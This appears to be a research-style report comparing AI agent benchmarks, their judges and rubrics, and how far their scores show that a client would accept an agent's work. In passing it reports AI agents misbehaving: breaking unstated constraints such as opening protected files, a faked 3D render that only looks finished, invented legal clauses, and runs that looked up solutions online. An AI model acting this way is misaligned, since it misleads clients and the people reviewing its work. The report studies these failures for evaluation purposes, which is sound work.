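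A GDPval-AA rating can't be converted into a GDPval score. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 962. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should win about 96% of comparisons between the two. Their GDPval scores against professionals were 84.9% and 67.3%. If ties count as wins, the same formula turns those scores into a win rate of only about 73% for GPT-5.5 over Gemini. The two evaluations use different judges and scaffolds, and the published figures don't show which difference matters more.

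Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating in that table, at 1,760, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. These ratings imply that Fable 5 would win 52% of comparisons between the two models.

### Why experts preferred the professional's version

For a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI model sort the graders' written reasons into types of fault. The table combines their detailed categories into broader types and gives each as a share of all comparisons.

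| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Not following instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Bad formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Failing to follow instructions was the most common fault for all four models. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, ignored the input data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 most often left out requested content. Factual errors were rare, though a grader with an hour may not have checked every number.

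These faults explain only some of the losses. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the three types of fault add up to about 15%. In many of the other losses, the grader may have preferred the professional's version without finding anything badly wrong with Claude's.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of failures in GPT-5 deliverables that had lost the blind comparison. About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the original grader, preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, roughly 48%, were "acceptable but subpar".

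Many of GPT-5's formatting faults were easy to see, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to convert every page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the files with the request before submitting them. With this prompt, GPT-5 visually inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

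The win rate rose by only five percentage points. Experts had evidently been disregarding some of the ugly formatting, or had other reasons to prefer the professional's version. The prompt may not account for the whole increase, because the researchers also improved the scaffold and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

### Why the two benchmarks gave such different results

Even the same model does far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its GDPval comparisons but completed at most four of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects, or 1.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval in April 2026 and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index in July. By then the Remote Labor Index agents had a much better set-up than at launch, so a poor set-up can't be the main explanation for the gap.

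GDPval's prompts contain all the information the agent needs, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. But Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index also supplies everything needed. GDPval's prompts may give more guidance on how to do the work, which could explain part of the gap between results on the two benchmarks, but probably not much of it.

The public GDPval tasks take a professional a median of 5 hours, compared with 11.5 for Remote Labor Index projects. Agents' win rates on GDPval were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But length can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5.5's scores on the two benchmarks. A quarter of the public GDPval tasks take 10 hours or more. Even if GPT-5.5 had won or tied every comparison on the shorter tasks, it would have needed to win or tie about 40% on the longest quarter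 to reach 84.9% overall. That 40% is more than six times its score on the Remote Labor Index.

The deliverable for most GDPval tasks is a single file, typically a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many Remote Labor Index projects require video, audio or 3D models instead. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing, and GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software.

The faults suggest that agents actually produced worse work on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators found corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of deliverables, while GDPval's graders gave unusable files as a reason in only 0.8% of GPT-5's comparisons. The two studies covered different sets of agents and recorded faults differently, but the gap is very large.

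GDPval includes film editors and audio technicians as well as accountants, so comparing occupations could in principle isolate the effect of file type. But five public tasks per occupation are too few for a firm answer, and the occupations also differ in other ways.

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators know which version came from an AI and spend far less time on each judgment than GDPval's graders. These differences could make them harsher or more lenient, and no study has had both groups judge the same deliverables. Still, any judge would fail an empty file, and the Remote Labor Index found no wrongful rejections in its own check.

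A tie counts as a success on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index if GDPval's wins and ties are added together. But the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work, so if the AI's and the human's deliverables were equally bad, the result would be a tie on GDPval but a failure on the Remote Labor Index.

This extra requirement seems to have mattered little at launch. Manus's Elo rating implies that evaluators would prefer its work to the professional's about 6% of the time, above its 2.5% automation rate but far below GDPval's scores.

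The Remote Labor Index also scores each project by a majority vote of three evaluators, while GDPval averages individual verdicts. If every GPT-5 deliverable had an independent 39% chance of a favorable verdict from each grader, majority voting would lower GPT-5's score only to about 34%.

The kind of work is therefore the most likely main cause, but the evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the file type from that of the software and skills needed to make the file, or to determine how much the use of different judges contributed. Having GDPval's experts compare Remote Labor Index deliverables blind would at least settle the question about judges.

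### Preferred and acceptable are different things

A grader can prefer an agent's deliverable that no client would accept. If the professional's version has a serious mistake, the agent's only has to be less bad. Professionals' work isn't always acceptable either: METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches. If a client would accept anything at least as good as an acceptable professional version, then

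P(accept) ≥ P(win or tie) − P(professional's version is unacceptable)

If clients would reject 10% of the professionals' versions, a score of 84.9% would mean they would accept at least 74.9% of the agent's work. If they would reject 30% of the professionals' versions, that minimum would fall to 54.9%.

Even this limit depends on graders caring about the same things as the client. One GDPval task asks for a price quote for medical equipment that meets World Health Organization standards. A grader might prefer the AI's quote to the professional's because it is clearer and looks better, without noticing that one item doesn't meet the standard. The hospital couldn't use that quote.

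Conversely, a client may accept work that loses the comparison. GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time, so it lost at most 61%. If 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use. The other 82%, more than twice its win rate, might have been acceptable.

That 82% is probably too high. Nobody rated whether the winning deliverables were fit for use, and the examples of "bad" work were extreme, such as "rambling nonsense" or completely irrelevant answers. The scale also had no category for work that needed corrections before use. An expert might have rated an otherwise sound report with two wrong figures "acceptable but subpar", while a client would have sent it back.

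## Requirements the brief does not state

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give agents everything they need to do the job, but real clients often don't. A hidden requirement is something the client needs that the brief doesn't state or that the agent has to piece together from other files. To measure how much these requirements matter, researchers have scattered them through large collections of documents or deleted them from the instructions. In some experiments, the agent can ask a simulated client about what is missing.

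### Four kinds of hidden requirement

An agent can find some unstated requirements in the client's files. Suppose the bakery's brief gives its old address, but the input files include an email from the landlord about the shop's move next month. An agent that reads the email can put the new address in the advertisement. Other requirements follow from professional convention. An animator knows that an advertisement needs music licensed for commercial use, whether or not the client mentions it.

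Some requirements depend on the client's taste or on other choices only the client can make. The owner may dislike cartoon loaves with faces, or may want captions for the screen in the shop window. The agent can't find these requirements in the files or infer them from how animators usually work, but it could ask the client.

Clients discover some requirements only when they see a draft. For example, a bakery owner might watch the first version of a video, notice that it shows almost nothing but wedding cakes, and realise that passers-by will think the shop doesn't sell bread. The agent couldn't have learned this by asking beforehand, because the owner didn't know it either.

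### Requirements scattered through files

In June, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 tasks. The tasks belong to four simulated business projects, each several weeks long, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry. The agent has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations. The information it needs is spread over nearly 2,000 files, including collections of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict one another.

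AI models mark each rubric check as a pass or a fail. They also compare pairs of submissions on the quality of analysis and presentation, but nobody judges whether a client would accept the work.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score at launch, but it passed every check on only three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. The benchmark is easier than a real project in one respect, because an early mistake doesn't carry over into later work. Agents do each task separately, and later tasks may come with standard versions of earlier work.

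Scattered information explains only some of the failures. The stronger models failed about 45% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 60% of those that needed five or more files. Checks that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole 15-point difference.

The reasons for failure change as models improve. Weaker models mostly missed relevant files, handed in unusable work or handed in nothing. Stronger models more often overlooked requirements in the task or the source files. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common at every level.

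Part of this shift is almost automatic. Nobody notices that an agent would have used last year's tax rate until it can produce a working spreadsheet, and then the tax rate becomes the reason it fails. The published figures are also shares of each group's failures, so they don't show that stronger models overlook more requirements in total. If a weak model fails 80 of 100 checks and a strong one fails 50, and each fails 20 of them by overlooking a requirement, then overlooked requirements make up 25% of the weak model's failures and 40% of the strong one's. The shift still matters to a client, because a wrong tax rate is much harder to spot than a missing file.

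By early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1,811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Fable 5.2 with 1,781. The ratings combine the rubric results with the two kinds of comparison. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 changed only the calculation of the ratings, which now accounts for the reliability of the judgments, and the order of the models stayed largely the same. The ratings don't show how far newer models have improved on Fable 5's all-pass rate of 3%.

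### The same task with less information

Running the same task with and without a piece of information shows more clearly how much its absence hurts performance. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for GDPval by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the drop, and the experiment covered only one model, on an earlier version of the public tasks.

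*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, separates the effects of different gaps. It uses 48 computer tasks, each with six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were vague or missing. Five models ran in four scaffolds, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Programs checked whether the agent had finished the original task and obeyed the original constraints, including any it had never seen.

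| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the brief left out the goal, which a client would notice. Leaving out the constraints did not change how often they finished, but every finished job broke a rule, and a client who saw only the final file might not find out.

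The zero is partly due to the study's design. The researchers gave agents tools that could open protected files, and in one scheduling task they deleted the instruction not to use such material. A person who had never heard of the rule might have broken it too. Without a human baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to the agents' poor judgment and how much to rules that nobody could have guessed.

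*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is designed to test only unstated requirements that a sensible person would expect. Two experts had to agree that each expectation was widely shared and that the agent could find what it needed by looking around. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user expects it to keep active projects and files without a backup, and the agent can check for both before deleting anything.

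The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents mishandle ordinary requests. An AI model also simulated the phone apps and files the agent worked with.

Researchers have done less to test whether agents follow professional conventions in paid work. SWE-Gate comes close to such a test because it draws its requirements from real code reviews. The agents it tested often broke requirements even when the instructions stated them, so a fuller brief would have prevented only some of the failures.

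### Whether agents notice and ask

In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could recover missing information by asking for it. They had an AI model shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, often cutting error messages and code. Another model, which had the full text, played the user. When told they had to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more issues than they did from the shortened text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues this way as it did when given the full text.

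When they weren't told they could ask questions, the models almost never did. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then mixed full and shortened issues and told the agents they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 still asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues. This fell to 18% when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any version of the prompt.

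In *LHAW*, a study from Scale AI, newer models asked for missing information more often than older ones. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from prompts in three benchmarks, making 285 incomplete versions. The table shows results on 100 of these, taken from a test of how well agents use software tools. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

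| Model | Full prompt | Information removed | Removed, but able to ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered a little over half of what Opus 4.5 had lost. The measured drop is probably somewhat too large, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved with the full prompt. A model that had solved a task by luck might have failed on a second attempt even with the full prompt.

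The same models behaved differently on coding tasks. Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 11% of its attempts and gained nothing from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

Questions also take up the client's time. In one set of 300 attempts, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, and it asked 266 questions. In another set, they told it that the user was very busy, and it asked 124. The 142 extra questions raised its partial-credit score by about nine percentage points. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete coding tasks, warns that unnecessary questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's working context with irrelevant material.

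### How many seconds is a quick pit stop?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is one of the hardest tests of whether an agent asks for clarification. It has 300 tasks, half of them coding problems and half database questions, and each has three to five pieces of information that are missing, vague or contradictory. The agent usually can't see these gaps from the instructions and finds them only after it has started work.

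One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Suppose 120 stops in the database took less than 22 seconds and 310 took less than 23. An agent that assumes a limit of 23 seconds can write an otherwise correct query and report 310. If the client meant 22 seconds, that answer is more than twice the correct number, but nothing about it looks wrong.

The agent can avoid this by asking how many seconds count as quick. An AI model stands in for the client and gives the time limit only if the agent asks about it. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question", so a general request for more details doesn't help. The agent must find the other gaps in the same way, because it can't complete the task correctly without resolving all of them.

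The four models tested solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when the prompt contained all the information. When the models had to ask for the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% and GPT-5.4 solved 17%. On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

These low scores partly reflect the need to resolve every gap, so an agent can ask mostly sensible questions and still deliver work that fails. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, close to its actual score of 39%. On the coding tasks, where it resolved 35% of the gaps, the same calculation gives 7%, compared with an actual 9.4%.

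### The objection that a freelancer would ask

AA-Briefcase, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all require agents to work without asking the client questions. AA-Briefcase's prompt tells the agent that it can't contact the user and should record its assumptions when it submits the work. A freelancer who was unsure about something important would ask the client, so these tests may understate what agents could do in a normal working relationship.

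The objection is weaker when the answer is in the files, because a careful agent can find it without help. Even then, an employee would often save an hour by asking a colleague which spreadsheet was current. The objection is strongest for choices that only the client can make. If the bakery's video lacks captions, a test that doesn't allow questions can't distinguish an agent that would have asked about them from one that would have guessed anyway.

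Defenders of silent tests can reply that agents often don't ask questions when they have the chance. Huang and colleagues found that agents working from incomplete instructions asked for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four scaffolds, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. The choice of scaffold made more difference than the choice of model, so developers may be able to get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

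Nobody answered the questions in that experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is the actual result, and F is the average result with complete instructions. Averaged over all runs, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing. When constraints are missing, it rises only from 0% to 3.2%, mainly because agents rarely asked about them. So agents were least likely to ask when they went on to finish the job and break the client's rules. These estimates are generous because they assume that one question gets a complete answer.

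A vague instruction may do more harm than a missing one when agents can ask questions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents that could not get answers succeeded in 25.0% of runs with a vague goal and less often with a missing one. When answers were available, the order reversed, with success rates of 31.6% for a vague goal and 36.6% for a missing one. A likely explanation, from Pu and colleagues, is that a phrase such as "the file" encourages a confident wrong guess, while an obvious gap may prompt a question.

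The newest models have made the reply much weaker. By December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% across all 300 tasks, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, so the two top models must be finding and resolving most of the gaps.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, compared with 24% in the original results, which suggests that the testing changed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so later models may have seen them in training. But Muse Wonder solved 239 tasks, so even if it had memorised all 200 public ones, it must have solved at least 39 of the 100 private ones, a success rate four times GPT-5.4's overall rate.

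The system prompt in these tests tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The results therefore show that the best agents can ask good questions when told to, but not that they would do so without the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models in *AM-Bench*, solves 32% of the HiL-Bench tasks, so it very likely asked far more often there than agents typically did in *AM-Bench*. The instruction to ask probably explains part of that difference, though the tasks also differ.

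Silent tests probably understate what a model like Fable 5.2 could achieve for a client who invites questions and answers them. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the simulated clients reply at once and always know the answer. A real bakery owner might take a day to reply or say that any length is fine.

### Taste and second thoughts

A high score on HiL-Bench doesn't show that an agent can find out what a client likes. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it had a single, unambiguous answer, such as the number of seconds in a quick pit stop. This rule excludes questions of taste, such as whether the bakery's video should feel warm or modern. Most other experiments in this area have the same limitation, because a program or simulated user needs a definite answer to work from.

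*From Chat to Interview* (2026) is an exception. It tests AI interviewers that try to draw out a user's unstated requirements, and scores style separately from content and interaction. Models that simply chatted with the user scored below 0.01 on style because they rarely raised the subject. The paper's own method, which gives the interviewer a structured set of topics to cover, scored 0.55 on style, 0.64 on content and 0.74 on interaction. Getting agents to ask about taste therefore seems fairly easy. But a client who says "warm and traditional" still leaves most decisions to the designer, and the interview doesn't test whether the agent can produce something the client would like.

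None of these experiments covers needs that the client discovers only on seeing a draft, because each fixes the right answer before the agent starts. The closest is UserBench, which Pu and colleagues say uses simulated users who start with incomplete goals and reveal their preferences bit by bit, but those users already have the preferences they reveal. A proper test would need a client who could look at the first version, change the request and judge the second version. It would be hard to score fairly, because two agents' drafts would lead the same client to request different changes, and the agents would then be working to different briefs.

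## Strict rubrics and automated judges as substitutes for the client

Having people judge whether a client would accept an agent's work is slow and expensive, so several organisations have looked for cheaper substitutes. Some write rubrics so strict that any work that passes should be acceptable. Others have an AI model judge the work instead of a person. Neither approach involves a client, so the value of each depends on how closely its verdicts match those of people who have judged the same work.

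### Rubrics written by maintainers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers turned their own standards for merging code into rubrics, and spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. Programs check whether an agent's patch works, breaks nothing and stays within the files it should touch, and an AI model grades readability and style.

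Some of the checks address faults in older benchmarks. If an agent gives a function a different name from the one the hidden tests expect, an AI model adapts the tests. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code to confirm that they fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Before a task went into the benchmark, its author tried to get a deliberately bad patch to pass the rubric, then tried to get a good but unusual one to fail.

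Each check is either a blocker or a non-blocker, and the score is

score = weight of checks passed / total weight, if every blocker passes; otherwise 0

In one task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ program and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The user sees the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainers made this inconsistency a blocker. The other checks and all the weights in this table are invented.

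| Check | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings print correctly | Yes | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| Long warnings use the new function throughout | Yes | 20 | Fail | Pass |
| The agent's tests detect the original problem | No | 20 | Pass | Fail |
| The code is readable | No | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| **FrontierCode score** | | | **0%** | **80%** |

With ordinary partial credit, both patches would get 80%.

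Zero is a harsh score for patch A, because a maintainer could ask for the change in one sentence and the task description doesn't explain how to treat the later lines of a warning. A human contributor might well have made the same choice. Cognition's launch post reports no human baseline, so we can't tell how many good human patches would also score zero. For comparison, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

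### FrontierCode's scores and its 81% claim

At launch, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. If Opus 4.8 used the same settings throughout, these figures imply a score of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on which tasks Cognition included.

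Failed blockers account for most of the lost points. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 passed every blocker in 57.6% of its attempts at the full set and scored 53.8%. Patches that passed every blocker therefore earned about 93% of the available weight on average, so the score is close to the percentage of attempts that passed every blocker.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on it, followed by Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Comparing these scores with Opus 4.8's launch score would not measure progress, because the tasks have changed.

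Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes. Later in their post, they describe the 81% as a reduction in "misclassification errors" compared with "other leading benchmarks", and those errors also include good solutions that fail. The figure comes from an analysis of trajectories, which are records of agents' runs. They don't say how many runs Cognition examined or who decided which solutions were really wrong.

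The claim also depends on the denominator of the false-positive rate. Suppose that one in ten passing patches is wrong on both benchmarks. If agents pass 80% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 20% of FrontierCode tasks, false positives make up 8% of all runs on the first and 2% on the second. As a share of all runs, FrontierCode's rate would be 75% lower only because its tasks are harder to pass.

A more convincing test would have maintainers review agents' patches without seeing the rubric results, as METR's did, and then count how often their verdicts matched the rubrics'. Lu and colleagues report no such test. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which stops agents from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics.

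Cognition also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, because it helps define good code while selling products that write it. According to its *Research* page, the company trains its own models for software engineering. The launch post's text gives scores only for other companies' models, so simple favouritism is unlikely. A subtler risk is that the rubrics reward habits Cognition already trains its models to have.

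### Legal work in which every criterion is a blocker

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, uses an even stricter rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task. In one task, a law firm partner working on a $458 million takeover wants to know which of the target's contracts contain terms that apply when the company changes hands. The agent gets eight important contracts mixed with other files and has to write a memo, which is graded on 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

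AI judges mark each criterion, and a task counts as complete only if it meets them all. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the deal's terms. This is convincing for missed risks, but the rubrics also cover formatting and severity ratings. A partner who found one wrong severity rating in a good memo would probably correct it and carry on. FrontierCode separates blockers from non-blockers, which is closer to how people review work.

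The all-or-nothing rule greatly lowers the scores. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first results in May, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of tasks. The table shows later results from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026) and Vals AI (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026).

| Tester | Model | Criteria passed | Tasks with every criterion passed |
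|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 7.5% |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Vals AI, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

If failures were independent and each task had 60 criteria, Gemini 4 Argon would complete only about 10% of tasks. Its actual rate is more than twice that, so its failures tend to fall on the same tasks.

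All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria a memo meets would pass a flawless 60-criterion memo only 55% of the time. Vals AI reduces the influence of any one judge by averaging the results from two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Faulty criteria do similar damage. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 private test tasks (14%) had been impossible to complete. Hardly anyone would have noticed these criteria if the benchmark had given partial credit.

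### When a hallucination cancels all credit

A rubric that lists what a memo has to contain can't also list every false statement an agent might add. A memo could therefore make all 57 required points and also describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. Artificial Analysis and Harvey addressed this in a new version of the test, in which AI models compare each deliverable with its source documents. They added this check because, in Harvey's studies, hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

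Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* distinguishes material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a substantive point, from minor ones, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. Minor hallucinations don't affect a task's score, but a single material one sets it to zero. Without one, the score is the share of three AI judges that find the work meets every criterion. If two of the three pass the takeover memo on all 57 criteria, it scores 67%, or zero if it also includes an invented clause that would mislead the partner.

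| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passes the most criteria of the 15 highest-ranked entries but ranks tenth. Anyone choosing a model by the number of criteria passed would pick one that averages more than one seriously misleading statement per memo.

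The rule probably also changes how models rank. On Vals AI's leaderboard, which doesn't have the rule, Muse Wonder Full beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 23.3% to 16.3%, while Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. The rule may not fully explain the difference, because the two testers also use different judges and tools, and Vals AI warns against comparing their results.

### Whether expert rubrics identify better work

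Strictness doesn't help if the rubric measures the wrong things. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. Pass-or-fail criteria are poorly suited to such work.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rubric and a direct comparison identify the better of several answers. They took 30 tasks and their expert-written rubrics from an older Harvey benchmark, and told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). For each task, each of the 51 practising lawyers who judged the answers either marked three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

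The researchers measured success by rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and around 0 means no relation. The lawyers' comparisons averaged 0.91. Their rubric marks averaged only 0.15, although marking an answer took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes versus 1.9 for a comparison. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, a better and a worse answer got the same mark.

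The high correlation comes from pooling about 17 lawyers' verdicts on each pair of quality levels. A single comparison favoured the intended answer only 66.9% of the time, and rubric marks favoured it 54.2% of the time.

Length explains a lot of this advantage. The better answers were usually longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. If that applied to every comparison, removing it would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%, only slightly better than the rubrics. Some of the effect may be legitimate, though, because careful legal work may need to be longer. The "better" answers were also defined as those a model wrote when instructed to write a better answer. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a rubric is valid just because experts wrote it, but it doesn't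 show which answers a client would have accepted.

### The Remote Labor Index's automated judge

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an AI agent. This judge opens the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much of the work by Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the human evaluators had. It then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

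| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Tuning the threshold guaranteed that the totals for the earlier models would match. It didn't guarantee that the judge accepted the same deliverables as people. Let a be the share of work that people accept, s the share of this acceptable work that the judge also accepts, and f the share of unacceptable work that it wrongly accepts. Then

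judge's acceptance rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

The judge accepted only 3.3% of the earlier models' deliverables, so even if all of those were bad, f, the share of unacceptable deliverables that the judge accepted, was at most about 3.4%. For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the judge accepted 43. The judge therefore accepted at least 28 of the 225 projects that people rejected, so f was at least 12.4%. For Opus 4.8 it was at least 11.4%. The judge was more than three times as likely to accept unacceptable work from these two models as from the earlier ones.

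A change in the models' success rate can't explain this. If s and f had stayed the same, the judge would have accepted at most 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work. The newer models' failures must have been harder for the judge to recognise. An empty file or an eight-second video is easy to reject, whereas GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render looks fine until somebody opens the 3D model. According to the Center, judging such work requires operating professional software, which agents are worst at, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

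In the newer runs, a second agent, the critic, reviewed each deliverable, and the working agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This may have made automated judging less reliable, because the process removes faults that an AI reviewer can detect and leaves those it can't, many of which an automated judge would also miss. The Center hasn't tested this, but it could do so by running the judge on work from the same model with and without a critic.

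The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the Center names only six models, and two of them were much better than the rest. Those two differ by only two projects in the judge's scores, compared with five in the human verdicts.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built a grader for GDPval from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons as the human experts. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, it agrees with a human expert 66% of the time, and two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. The verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the professional's, and

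agreement = average of 1 − |human verdict − grader's verdict|

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader scores 16 points above 50% and the experts score 21 points above it, so the gap between them is bigger than "within 5%" suggests.

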